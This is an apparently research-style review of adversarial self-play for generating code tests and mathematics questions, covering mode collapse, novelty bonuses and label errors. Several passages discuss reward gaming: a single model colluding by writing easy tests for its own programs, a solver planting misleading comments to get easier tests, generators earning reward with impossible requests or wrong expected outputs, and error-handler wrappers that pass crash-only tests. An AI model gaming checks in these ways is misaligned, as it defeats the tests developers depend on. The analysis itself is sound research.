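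Rank is a slightly misleading guide to how many tests a suite needs. One of the paper's examples has four wrong programs, four tests and a rank of 3. One test catches three of the programs and another catches the fourth, so two tests are enough to catch all four. The third test implied by the rank is needed only to tell the programs apart. Reporting the number of faults detected separately from the number of different detection patterns is a clearer way to judge a generator.

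Detection patterns can also miss differences between tests, because they depend on which faulty programs are in the collection. If no program in the collection mishandles negative numbers, a test for negative numbers looks useless. Including programs that the solver wrote at several points in training would make the collection more relevant.

### Focus or collapse in threeSum

Wang and colleagues published the threeSum suites as evidence of targeting, but the suites also changed in variety. Before training, four of the eight inputs contained repeated numbers. The other four included an empty list and [1, 2, 3, 4], which has no triplet with the required sum. After training, all eight inputs contained repeated numbers and at least one valid triplet. Every input in both suites used a target sum of 0, so training didn't cause that uniformity. Three of the problem's existing tests use other targets.

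The table compares the suites on the solver's published program and on two invented programs that are correct apart from the fault described. Each cell shows how many tests expose the fault.

| Fault | Before training | After training | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports some triplets twice (published program) | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Returns nothing, instead of an empty list, when there is no triplet | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
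| Ignores the target and always looks for a sum of 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The later suite detects a fault that the earlier suite missed, but misses another that the earlier suite detected. If all eight later tests counted towards the solver's reward, the published program would get 0.25 and both invented programs would get the full reward.

This concentration may still be right for training. The generator reads one program at a time, and if that program's only flaw is repeated triplets, a test with an empty list would be wasted. Six tests for one flaw are more than necessary, but a narrow suite does little harm if the suites for other programs cover other flaws and the generator moves on to other flaws once the solver has fixed this one.

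The generator has collapsed if it keeps writing the same lists for programs that already handle them. One could test this by showing the trained generator the program that returns nothing and checking whether the generator tries an input without a triplet. A single published example isn't enough to tell whether the generator has collapsed.

### Questions that differ only on the surface

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) investigated why R-Zero's gains fade. R-Zero's penalty for similar wording fell during training, which suggested that its mathematics questions were becoming more varied. But the questions became more similar in how they would be solved, both within rounds and between them.

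The penalty has two gaps. It covers only the current batch, so the question writer can return to questions from earlier rounds without being penalized. It is also based only on wording. In one set of examples, three questions ask for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent, each in a slightly different sentence. In another, three questions ask for the smallest *n* such that *n*, *n* + 1 and *n* + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, and only the numbers change.

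To compare the skills that questions require, Li and colleagues have a coding model translate each question into a short Python function that solves it. They prompt the model to use neutral variable names and to move the question's numbers into the function's arguments. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits becomes two equations in *x* and *y*, and a puzzle about cars and motorcycles should produce nearly the same function. An embedding model for code then turns each function into a vector, and the similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

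The system, also called R-Diverse, stores the vectors of useful questions from every earlier round. For a new question, let *m* be its highest similarity to any stored question and *a* its average similarity to all of them. The penalty is

0.5 × max(0, *m* − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, *a* − 0.25)

The part with *m* discourages close copies, and the part with *a* discourages questions in areas that earlier rounds have covered heavily. If *m* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.45, the penalty is 0.3, which is large compared with the maximum reward of 0.5 for suitable difficulty. R-Diverse also uses the new similarity measure within each batch, and it fills 30% of the solver's training set with old questions to limit forgetting.

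The paper compares the two systems over five rounds, starting from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Rounds of training | R-Diverse, 4B | R-Zero, 4B | R-Diverse, 8B | R-Zero, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 42.6% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Three | 50.7% | 49.1% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| Five | 52.6% | 42.9% | 56.5% | 53.1% |

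R-Diverse's average rose in every round at both model sizes. R-Zero's average declined after about three rounds, and its smaller model lost almost all its gains.

The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so the steady rise is less certain than it looks. For the 4B model, the gain in the fourth round comes entirely from one volatile benchmark, the 2025 AIME competition, where the score rose from 6.3% to 16.0%, while the average over the other six benchmarks fell from 58.1% to 57.6%.

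R-Zero's decline also varies between experiments. Dineen and colleagues rewarded the solver in a slightly different way and used other benchmarks. After five rounds, their 4B model averaged 38.3%, up from 30.1% before training, while their 8B model had gained only half a point.

Removing R-Diverse's penalty for repeating earlier rounds lowered the 4B model's final average from 52.6% to 49.6%, and removing its skill measure lowered it to 50.5%. Both versions still scored above R-Zero's 42.9%, so R-Diverse's advantage doesn't depend on the skill measure alone.

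### Does the skill measure capture skills?

There is little evidence that questions with similar functions need the same skills. The paper reports no human check of this. Instead, GPT-4o judged whether each new question duplicated an old one. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse.

However, GPT-4o received only the three stored questions with the closest embeddings, so it couldn't find duplicates that the embeddings had missed. This favours R-Diverse, because its question writer earned more reward for scoring low on the same measure. It may have learned to write familiar questions whose functions look unusual. The prompt also told GPT-4o to lean towards "duplicate" in unclear cases and to count any two questions that use the same core technique as duplicates, which raises the percentages for both systems.

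Mathematicians could compare pairs of questions from the full range of similarity scores, without seeing the scores. A cheaper check would be to repeat the analysis with a different coding model and embedding model, neither of which influenced the training.

### Why training favours repetition

A generator can become repetitive even when the reward treats all successful tests equally. Suppose it has a 30% chance of writing a test with duplicates and a 5% chance of writing one with negative numbers, and both defeat the solver. A GRPO group of eight tests then has a 94% chance of including at least one with duplicates, but only a 34% chance of including one with negative numbers. Training therefore reinforces the common type much more often, which makes it even more common.

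Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived this effect for an idealised model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i* and *a*ᵢ is its advantage (here not divided by the standard deviation), then during training

d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

Two equally good tests have the same advantage, and if it is positive, the more likely test becomes even more likely relative to the other. The paper calls the resulting collapse inevitable, even for equal rewards, but under the equation, this happens only if some other tests are worse. If every test earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. The effect also weakens as the worse tests disappear.

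Many systems add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best generator under such a penalty never rules out any output completely, but that generator can still make some outputs very unlikely. The paper shows that it multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(*V*/τ), up to a constant, where *V* is the output's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.01, a reward that is higher by 0.1 makes an output about 22,000 times as likely as another that started with the same probability.

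Equally rewarded outputs would keep their original proportions at that optimum, but training may never reach it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model that writes one token at a time may be unable to produce the ideal mixture of all valid outputs, but can easily memorise a single one. Memorising one output is the easier solution when the KL penalty is weak.

### Novelty bonuses and archives

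One remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for outputs unlike the others. Sinha and colleagues get a similar effect by dividing each output's reward by the share of its group that has the same outcome. Suppose eight suites each earn 1, and six of them rely on duplicates while only one uses negative numbers. Each of the six then gets 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and the suite with negative numbers gets 1/0.125, or 8. In a simple grid task with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while this version found all four. To apply the method to code tests, someone has to decide which suites count as having the same outcome, and the detection pattern seems a natural choice.

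That bonus compares outputs only within a group, so it can't discourage a return to old habits. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, keeps a longer record. His system, Prism, divides mathematics into 128 clusters, using the embeddings of about 12,500 existing problems, and counts how often the question writer visits each cluster. The counts carry over from round to round but fade gradually, so a neglected cluster can become attractive again. A question's reward is

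*g* × (1 + 5 exp(−*n*/*n̄*))

where *n* is the count for its cluster and *n̄* is the average count. The factor *g* is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and it is zero when agreement is below 50% or above 90%. At the ideal difficulty, a question in an unvisited cluster earns 6, and one in a cluster with three times the average count earns 1.25.

Prism scored higher than five other systems on six of seven mathematics benchmarks. But it uses the same embeddings to reward coverage and to measure it, so its coverage figures can't show that the questions exercise more varied skills.

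Quality-diversity search, a family of methods from evolutionary computing, keeps the examples themselves. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible solutions into cells by behaviour and stores the best one found for each cell. A new candidate can replace only the solution in its own cell, so one successful type can't replace all the others.

For code tests, each cell could hold the shortest valid test with a particular detection pattern. In the table of six tests for the second-largest-number problem, the four tests that detect only the duplicates fault would belong to one cell, so the archive would keep only the shortest of them and hold three tests in total. The Mistake Book in Code-A1 has no such cells, so it can fill with near-copies of one test. It also drops tests as the solver learns to pass them.

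### What variety costs

A large bonus for novelty can outweigh difficulty. Under the method of Sinha and colleagues, a weak suite with a reward of only 0.2 gets 1.6 after scaling if it is the only one of its kind among eight. The six successful suites get only 1.33 each. In Prism, a question on which only 55% of the answers agree gets half the maximum *g*, but in an unvisited cluster its reward is still 3, more than twice that of an ideally difficult question in the busy cluster.

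The push for variety doesn't seem to have made R-Diverse's questions easier. Li and colleagues tested 200 questions from each round on the untrained model, with GPT-4o's answers as the key. The model got 47.5% of the first round's questions right and 39.0% of the fifth round's. As with R-Zero's matrix, chance or errors in the key could explain the difference.

The cost in validity is clearer. To force more variety, Dineen and colleagues blocked a random 25% of the question writer's vocabulary, with a new selection for each batch. They exempted the tokens needed for formatting. They then had GPT-4.1-mini check the questions from the fifth round:

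| Model and method | Questions with a correct stated answer | Questions of suitable difficulty | Suitable questions with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary R-Zero | 37.7% | 11.8% | 275 |
| 4B, blocked vocabulary | 31.9% | 15.3% | 269 |
| 8B, ordinary R-Zero | 38.0% | 6.4% | 163 |
| 8B, blocked vocabulary | 32.4% | 17.6% | 325 |

R-Zero's answers were often wrong already, and blocking part of the vocabulary lowered their accuracy by about six percentage points. The number of usable questions still doubled for the 8B model, because many more had a suitable difficulty, but it barely changed for the 4B model. Blocking raised the Vendi score at both sizes even among questions with correct answers, so the added variety did not come only from errors.

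The results also depended on the solvers' size. Compared with ordinary R-Zero, the 8B solver's average rose by 4.4 points, while the 4B solver's fell by 1.8. Blocking only 15% of the vocabulary raised the 4B solver's average by one point, which suggests that the smaller model couldn't work around the heavier restriction.

With code tests, a reference solution can remove many of the errors that novelty introduces, but a novelty bonus would still need a sensible definition of novelty. If the bonus rewarded unusual text, the generator could get it by changing the numbers in a list. A bonus for new detection patterns, meaning new combinations of programs that fail a test, is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. With eight programs, 256 patterns are possible, and a very large input could produce several of them without revealing a new fault if a few programs exceed the time limit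 on one run but not the next.

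## Tests that are trivial, impossible or wrong

A test can be unlike the generator's earlier tests and still be useless for training, because every program passes it, no program could pass it, or its expected output is wrong. The generator can earn reward for any of these tests, depending on how the reward is calculated.

### Can one model collude with itself?

When a single model writes both the programs and the tests, the main worry is that it will write trivial tests for its own programs. Wang and colleagues use two models in Code-A1 to prevent this self-collusion. They argue that a single model's reward for passing the tests would offset its penalty for writing weak ones.

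Their own reward formulas support part of this argument. Suppose all the tests are valid, there are no stored tests, and half of the generator's reward is for validity. If the program passes every test, the solver gets 1 and the generator gets 0.5, a total of 1.5. If it fails every test, the solver gets 0 and the generator gets 1, a total of 1. A single model trained to maximise the total would therefore do better with tests that its programs pass.

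But GRPO doesn't have to train on the total. In Code-A1, it compares the test sets for one program using only the generator's reward, and the easy set loses by 0.5 to 1. It compares programs in a separate group, using the solver's reward. If a shared model kept these groups separate, sharing would not by itself create an incentive to write weak tests. It would if the system added the two rewards together before comparing outputs, or if the model wrote a program and its tests as one output with one reward.

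The solver could also influence the tests indirectly, by learning to add misleading comments to its programs, such as a note that the difficult cases are already handled, if these led the generator to write easier tests. This could happen whether one model fills both roles or two models are used, although the generator's reward would then favour test sets written without regard to the comments.

Wang and colleagues assume collusion but don't demonstrate it. Their self-play baseline hides the programs from the test writer to prevent collusion, so it can't show whether collusion would otherwise have happened. As evidence of the risk, they cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by Denison and colleagues, which is about reward tampering by language models in general. A direct experiment would let the self-play model read its programs and then measure its tests on a fixed solver. If the model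 colluded, its tests would get easier for the fixed solver while its own programs passed more of them.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid collusion while using a single model. Their system, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), trains that model both to write programs and to read a program and write a test for it. The programs earn reward only for passing the tests that came with the dataset, so the model can't raise this reward by writing weak tests.

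The drawback is that the generated tests put no direct pressure on the solver. Any benefit to its programs has to come from what the shared model learns by looking for bugs. This may help slightly. A TCS model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 12.31% of TACO problems per attempt, compared with 11.16% for the same model trained for the same number of steps on writing programs alone.

For R-Zero, Huang and colleagues compared a shared model with two separate ones. R-Zero has no answer key for its mathematics questions, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The table shows the solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks and the share of these self-made labels that matched the answers of a Gemini model:

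| Round | Score, two models | Score, one model | Correct labels, two models | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48.06 | 47.31 | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| Two | 48.44 | 46.95 | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| Three | 49.12 | 45.57 | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| Four | 46.52 | 43.89 | 42.2% | 33.8% |

Separate models did better in every round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself, which would explain the less accurate labels. Collusion over easy questions, the reason Wang and colleagues give for using two models, is an unlikely explanation here because R-Zero's question writer earns nothing when all the solver's answers agree.

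### Valid tests that check very little

Even a separate generator will write trivial tests if the reward puts too much weight on validity. Wang and colleagues varied this weight in their smallest system. With a weight of 1.0, the generator earned reward only for valid tests, and it ended up writing trivial ones. Because the tests were easy, the solver's rewards rose, but the solver had little left to learn from them.

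With a weight of 0, the generator earned reward only when programs failed. Its policy entropy rose sharply and training became unstable. On the test-writing benchmark, its combined score for validity and fault detection was 3.94, only slightly above the untrained model's 3.63 and well below the 7.14 scored with the usual weight of 0.5.

This measure is a bit unfair to the generator trained with a weight of 0, though. At that weight, wrong expected outputs carry no penalty because the system corrects them during training. The benchmark doesn't correct them, so a generator could get better at finding revealing inputs and still score badly because it never learned to predict the outputs.

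Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this affects the solver much less than it affects the benchmark results. Wang and colleagues trained a generator to write only inputs and took every output from the reference solution. The share of valid tests on the benchmark fell from 27.05% to 11.18%, and the combined score fell to 2.43. But the solver's average over three sets of programming problems barely changed, from 56.95% to 56.59%, and its score on one of them, MBPP+, rose by about a point. They argue that having to predict outputs also keeps the generator away from impossible tests, but if so, the effect on the solver was small.

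TCS provides further evidence that rewarding correctness alone produces weak tests. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their 7-billion-parameter model only to write tests with correct outputs, and another to go on to write tests that expose faulty programs. Each model then wrote 16 programs per TACO problem and used tests to choose one. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct:

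| Training for test writing | Chosen with one public test | Chosen with the public test and the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs only | 35.83% | 36.70% |
| Correct outputs, then exposing faults | 36.26% | 39.40% |

The model's own tests added 0.9 percentage points in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Tests that are merely correct often let the faulty programs through.

Xu and colleagues also give no reward for a test that copies an example from the problem statement, because copying would otherwise be the safest way to earn the correctness reward. The rule applies only to exact copies, so the model can get around it by changing one number. They have the model write one test at a time because they think a reward for several tests, such as the number of correct ones, would be too easy to exploit.

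### Questions that nobody can answer

A generator rewarded only when the solver fails earns the most from tests the solver always fails, even if no solver could pass them. For code, a reference solution can rule out impossible tests, but open-ended instructions have no such check.

Language Self-Play, which Kuba and colleagues trained on instructions it wrote for itself, is a useful example. It started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The basic version is a minimax game, in which the model is trained to write answers that score high and instructions that lead to low-scoring answers.

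The paper gives one sample instruction from each of three points in training. After 500 iterations, the model generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student-led projects. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters.

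The solver wrote that both later tasks were very difficult, "if not impossible", and then attempted them anyway. Its submarine design gives the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but the correct figure is about 11 times. Training on answers like this mostly means that the scoring model picks between bad answers by how good they sound.

Three samples can't establish a trend, but we would expect a reward for low scores to produce instructions like these. The prompt prohibited requests for anything a language model can't do, but this apparently didn't prevent them.

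One of the two safeguards Kuba and colleagues use is a KL penalty, which discourages meaningless strings that happen to get low scores. It does much less to prevent fluent requests for something impossible, because these can still be fairly probable under the original model.

The other safeguard is a quality score from 0 to 7. The original model scores each exchange, and the system adds that score to the rewards for both roles. Two points are for an instruction with an identifiable task and clear, specific wording. The other five are for the answer, including whether it is useful and complete. No criterion covers whether the task is possible, so the submarine request could easily earn both instruction points.

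The points for the answer should still discourage impossible requests, since these are hard to answer well, but they discourage difficult requests for the same reason. The instruction writer now loses reward when the scoring model gives an answer a high score and gains reward when the quality grader does. Which effect is stronger depends on the scales of the two scores and how often the graders disagree.

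In one experiment, Kuba and colleagues applied self-play to a model that had already had ordinary reinforcement learning. Before self-play, it won 40.9% of comparisons with the original Llama model. Two identical models would each win about a third and tie the rest. Self-play without the quality score lowered the win rate to 40.0%, and self-play with the score raised it to 43.1%. When they started from the original model instead, the win rate reached 40.1% without the score and 40.6% with it.

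The quality score probably helps, but these differences are small for a benchmark of about 800 instructions, and it's unclear whether more sensible instructions are the reason. The paper's one example of degenerate training is the solver answering most requests in Python, which is a failure of the scoring model rather than a case of impossible instructions.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also rewards a question writer when the solver's answers score low, but it filters the questions before the solver trains on them. The question writer's reward is one minus the average score of the solver's answers, with a deduction for repeated wording and a negative reward for badly formatted output. The question writer then produces a large pool of questions, the solver answers each one several times, and the system keeps the questions whose answer scores varied most.

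If every answer to an impossible question scores 0.1, the scores don't vary, so the filter should remove the question. But the question writer still gets a reward of 0.9 for it, compared with only 0.5 for a useful question on which half the answers score 0.9 and half score 0.1. The filter protects the solver from impossible questions, but the reward still favors writing them, so a growing share of the pool may be wasted.

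Chu and colleagues report that their solver kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the systems they compared it with got worse after two. They attribute this mainly to retraining the scoring model alongside the other two. The result is encouraging for minimax training, but it doesn't show how well the filter works.

### Wrong answers that look like difficulty

In the second-largest-number problem, the correct output for [9, 9, 5] is 5. If there is no reference solution and the generator gives 9 as the expected output, the six faulty programs that keep duplicates return 9 and pass the test, while the two correct programs return 5 and fail. Training on this test would make the faulty programs more common.

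If the generator gave 3 as the expected output, all eight programs would fail, and a reward for failures would be at its maximum. The generator could therefore get more reward for a wrong expected output than for a test that finds a real bug. Even without this incentive, the generator makes more mistakes as inputs get harder, so a rise in the failure rate can be largely due to wrong expected outputs.

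R-Zero's self-made labels became less accurate over training. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the labels for the questions in Huang and colleagues' cross-play matrix were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Measured against the Gemini model's answers, accuracy was lower in every round and fell by 22 points instead of 16.

A wrong label does more harm than a question the solver learns nothing from. The label is the solver's own most common answer, and the solver earns 1 for each answer that matches it and 0 for any other. Whenever the most common answer is wrong, training makes it more likely and any correct answers less likely.

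R-Zero's main protection is a filter that keeps a question only if between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree with the most common one. Scattered answers often mean a question is ambiguous or badly posed, so removing such questions should improve the labels. But the filter also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, because they are too easy. These probably have the most reliable labels, so the filter keeps questions of suitable difficulty whose labels are uncertain.

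The filter still seems worthwhile overall. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter solver's average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 on mathematics benchmarks and from 31.15 to 26.69 on general reasoning.

A system's own labels don't always become less accurate as questions get harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that, like R-Zero, trains on its own labels, and reports that they became more accurate while the system moved on to harder questions. That system chooses questions from an existing collection, whereas R-Zero writes its own, so some of R-Zero's drop in label accuracy may come from badly posed questions rather than difficult ones.

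Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main reason R-Zero's solvers eventually get worse. They point out that their smallest model reached its best score when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the largest kept improving until only 48.8% were. But this comparison uses the labels from each model's best round. The labels from the round in which the score dropped seem more relevant:

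| Model size | Best round | Correct labels in best round | First drop of over one point | Correct labels in that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | One | 70.6% | Round three, from 27.15 to 25.05 | 50.8% |
| 1.7B | Two | 55.2% | Round three, from 39.20 to 37.03 | 52.2% |
| 4B | Three | 48.8% | Round four, from 49.07 to 46.52 | 42.2% |

The smallest model's score hardly changed in the second round and clearly fell only when about half of the labels were wrong. On this reading, the three models are much more alike. Training still doesn't fail at a single level of label accuracy, since the largest model improved slightly with 48.8% of its labels correct. But larger models may tolerate more errors, and wrong labels remain a plausible main cause of failure.

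Huang and colleagues propose instead that a model trained only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its own biases. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes a possible remedy for either problem. Its question writer is given human-written examples, and its solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty.

### Correct tests first, revealing tests second

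Xu and colleagues have a reference solution for every problem, so TCS can check each expected output. It is difficult to get the model to write tests that are both correct and revealing, so they train it for these qualities in two stages.

In the first stage, a test earns 1 if its expected output matches the reference's and 0 otherwise. The model reads one of its own recent programs while writing the test, but the program doesn't affect the reward. The second stage begins once about 75% of the tests are correct. The system clears its store of programs and refills it with ones that run but fail at least one of the dataset's tests. A test now earns 1 only if its expected output is correct and the program it was written for fails, whether by returning a wrong answer, crashing or running out of time.

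The second reward is too sparse to start with. Xu and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost nothing from it for a long time. This is a problem for GRPO because a group with no successful test provides no signal. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the model's tests are correct, and 10% of the correct ones expose the faulty program. Only 1% of the tests earn reward, so a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no successful test. If the first stage raises the share of correct tests to 75%, and 10% of those still expose the program, that chance falls to 29%.

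Code-A1 handles the same trade-off by adding a validity reward to a reward for failures. A trivial but correct test earns half the maximum reward in Code-A1, but nothing in the second stage of TCS. Adding the rewards gives a weak generator something to learn from at the start, but it also means that the generator is always rewarded for trivial tests. Because TCS doesn't reward these tests in its second stage, it needs the first stage to give a weak generator something to learn from.

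The evidence that the order matters is a plot of the generator's reward during training. Xu and colleagues don't report how good the tests would end up if the model trained only on the second reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 75% accuracy in 40 steps, while the smaller one took 200, so a stronger model might not need a separate first stage.

They also worked out how wrong tests affect the choice between programs. Let *e* be the share of tests with a wrong expected output, and let *d* be the share that are correct and expose a given faulty program, taking the faulty program that is hardest to expose. Suppose *N* programs include at least one correct one, and the model picks the program that passes the most of *K* independent tests. If *d* is greater than *e*, the chance of picking a faulty program is at most

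(*N* − 1) exp(−*K*(*d* − *e*)²/2)

In this formula, one extra wrong test cancels one extra revealing test, so a generator gains nothing from harder tests if its errors increase by the same amount. The first stage of TCS lowers *e* and the second raises *d*.

The formula is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. In the main TACO experiment, where *N* and *K* are both 16, the bound is above 1, and so uninformative, unless *d* exceeds *e* by at least 0.58. The measured results are more informative. For the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, choosing programs with its own tests raised accuracy only from 5.63% to 5.78%. After TCS training, the same method raised accuracy from 12.31% to 20.52%.

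### Counting only crashes and timeouts

*ACE* avoids wrong expected outputs by having no expected outputs in its tests. A program fails a test only if it crashes or exceeds the time or memory limit. This resembles fuzzing, an established way to test software by feeding it many unusual inputs to see whether it breaks.

*ACE* can't detect a program that runs normally but returns the wrong answer. The faulty sorting program returns 7 on [7, 7, 4], so the run counts as a success. The same happens with the scanning program that returns 0 for a list of negative numbers and the threeSum program that reports the same triplet twice. *ACE* can detect a program that divides by zero, reads past the end of a list or never finishes, but many mistakes in short programming exercises only produce a wrong answer.

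The reward also favours inputs that are awkward to read or very large. In a sample of 100 inputs from the last round of training, about 24% relied on unusual formatting and 12% on size. Another 30% used boundary or extreme values. (The paper gives these figures to a tenth of a percent, which isn't possible for a sample of 100, so they are only approximate.)

A solver could pass all of these tests by wrapping its whole program in an error handler that catches any crash and prints something. *ACE* acknowledges this risk, and its main defence is a second set of tests, which come from the dataset and do have expected outputs. The solver writes 16 programs for each problem, and the system keeps at most two for further training. To be kept, a program must pass at least 80% of the dataset's tests and finish normally on at least 30% of the generated inputs.

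*ACE* needs no reference solution, but it still depends on correct answers that others supplied. Only the dataset's tests detect silent bugs, and without them *ACE* could not tell a correct program from one that always prints zero. Even with these tests, the 80% threshold lets some silent bugs through.

The generated inputs seem to help. When random inputs replaced those of the trained generator, accuracy on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, fell from 34.8% to 30.7%. But this is hard to interpret, because accuracy was 24.9% when the generator was used without training, well below the result for random inputs. The paper's main results also give 46.7% for what appears to be the same fully trained model on the same benchmark, without explaining the difference.

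The paper is also unclear about what happens to inputs on which every program fails. According to its description, the system discards them. The printed algorithm, however, keeps them as undesirable examples for training the generator, because it counts an input as desirable only if at least one program fails and at least one finishes. The two accounts agree only if the system removes these inputs at an earlier step that the algorithm leaves out.

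The difference could matter a lot when all 16 programs share a flaw. Suppose they all crash on an input containing negative numbers, which the problem allows. If the system discards the input, the generator learns nothing from it. If the system labels it undesirable, training makes similar inputs less likely and steers the generator away from the flaw. Running a correct program on the input would show whether it was valid, but then *ACE* would need a reference solution after all.

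## Why a generator stops finding failures while blind spots remain

In most adversarial training runs, the generator eventually finds few new failures. *ACE* levelled off after four or five rounds and R-Zero after about three, and the generator in Lee and colleagues' UTRL made no notable progress in its third round. The training curve looks the same whether the solver has become correct or still has flaws that the generator isn't finding.

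### Four possible causes

Suppose all eight of the solver's programs for the second-largest-number problem scan the list while tracking the two largest values, and start both values at −1,000,000. They handle duplicates and ordinary negative numbers, but on [−5000000, −2000000, −9000000] they return −1,000,000 instead of −5,000,000. A generator that writes only numbers with small absolute values will find no failures, just as it would with eight correct programs.

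At least four things can stop a generator from finding new failures, and each has its own telltale sign:

| Cause | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|
| The solver is correct | Strong tests from outside the training run find no failures either |
| The generator is too weak | Outside tests find failures, but even a large sample of the generator's own tests does not |
| Disengagement | Nearly all the test sets in a training group earn the same reward for failures, but a large sample includes some tests that expose a flaw |
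| Cycling with forgetting | The solver fails tests that it passed earlier in training |

In disengagement, one side always wins, so neither gets a useful training signal. A weak generator often ends up in this state too, which is why the large sample matters. Suppose one in a thousand of the generator's lists has all its numbers below −1,000,000. A GRPO group of 40 tests would rarely include such a list, but a sample of 5,000 would contain about five. The generator can then already write the right test, but it rarely appears in training. If the sample contains none, more training of the same kind probably won't help.

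A generator that cycles still finds failures, but they are ones it has found before. The failure rate can stay high for a long time while other blind spots go untested.

### UTRL's third round

Published figures show that UTRL stalled while most of the solver's programs were still wrong, so a correct solver can't explain the stall. At the end of round two, the generator's discrimination reward was 0.447, meaning 44.7% of the solver's programs failed at least one valid test. On the benchmark's own tests, only 15.3% of the solver's programs were correct. So out of every 100 programs, about 85 were wrong, and the generator detected at most 45 of them and missed at least 40.

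This calculation assumes that both figures describe the same solver and the same problems. The solver is probably the same, since it stayed fixed during round two, but the problems may differ. The accuracy figure comes from 945 evaluation problems. Lee and colleagues describe the reward curve as an average over evaluation tasks too, but it might come from the 1,000 separate validation problems they used to decide when to stop training.

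Only a very large difference between the two sets of problems would change the conclusion. If the solver had been twice as accurate on the validation problems, about 25 of every 100 programs would still have been faulty and undetected. The solver's accuracy would have to be 55% for the generator to have caught every faulty program.

The same subtraction gives a rough history of the missed faults, per 100 programs:

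| Point in training | Correct | Faulty and detected | Faulty and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of round one, original solver | 7 or 8 | 63 | About 30 |
| Start of round two, trained solver | 15 | 38 | 47 |
| End of round two, same solver | 15 | 45 | 40 |

More faulty programs escaped detection at the end of round two than at the end of round one, even though the generator had improved in between.

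Lee and colleagues don't report the solver's accuracy in round three. But it is very unlikely to have jumped from 15% to near 100%, because the same model reached only 15.9% when they trained it directly on the dataset's own tests.

Disengagement is harder to rule out. A detection rate of 45% suggests a fairly even contest, but an average can hide problems on which one side always wins. If the generator caught all eight programs on 45% of the problems and none on the rest, all the test sets for a given problem would earn the same discrimination reward. The spread of rewards within groups, which the training system already computes, would show whether this happened. Forgetting is also possible, since no published result shows how the later solver did on the round-one tests.

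A weak generator still seems the most likely cause. When Lee and colleagues used the round-two tests to choose among Qwen3-8B's programs, they got a correct one on 14.9% of problems. Choosing with the benchmark's tests gave 20.3%, the highest possible score, because those tests also determined which programs counted as correct. So better tests exist that the generator wasn't writing. Many of its tests were also invalid. The paper gives the valid share as 57% in one place and more than 65% in another, so only seven or eight of the twelve tests for a typical problem could detect a failure.

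Part of the gap may come from the number of tests, since the benchmark has about 200 per problem and the generator writes twelve. This would be easy to check by sampling 17 test sets per problem from the trained generator, which also gives about 200 tests. If those tests together detected most of the faulty programs, the generator would be able to find the faults, but a single set of twelve tests would be too small to cover them.

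### Sorting networks that outgrew their tests

Researchers in evolutionary computing met these problems long before language models. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. The best network that people had found for 16 numbers, in 1969, used 60 comparisons. An earlier one used 65 and had been conjectured to be the shortest possible.

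Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations. In each generation, the better-scoring half survived and produced new networks by recombination and random changes. A network's score was the share of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly. After the first few generations, almost every viable network sorted most of the inputs, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. The best network from these runs needed 65 comparisons. GRPO similarly has little basis for distinguishing between programs when all eight pass.

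Then he let the tests evolve too, as a second population he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 inputs and scored a point for every input that the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. Whenever one imperfect type of network became common, inputs that defeated it spread. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Runs with fixed scoring usually got stuck within a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving tests showed no sign of this after tens of thousands.

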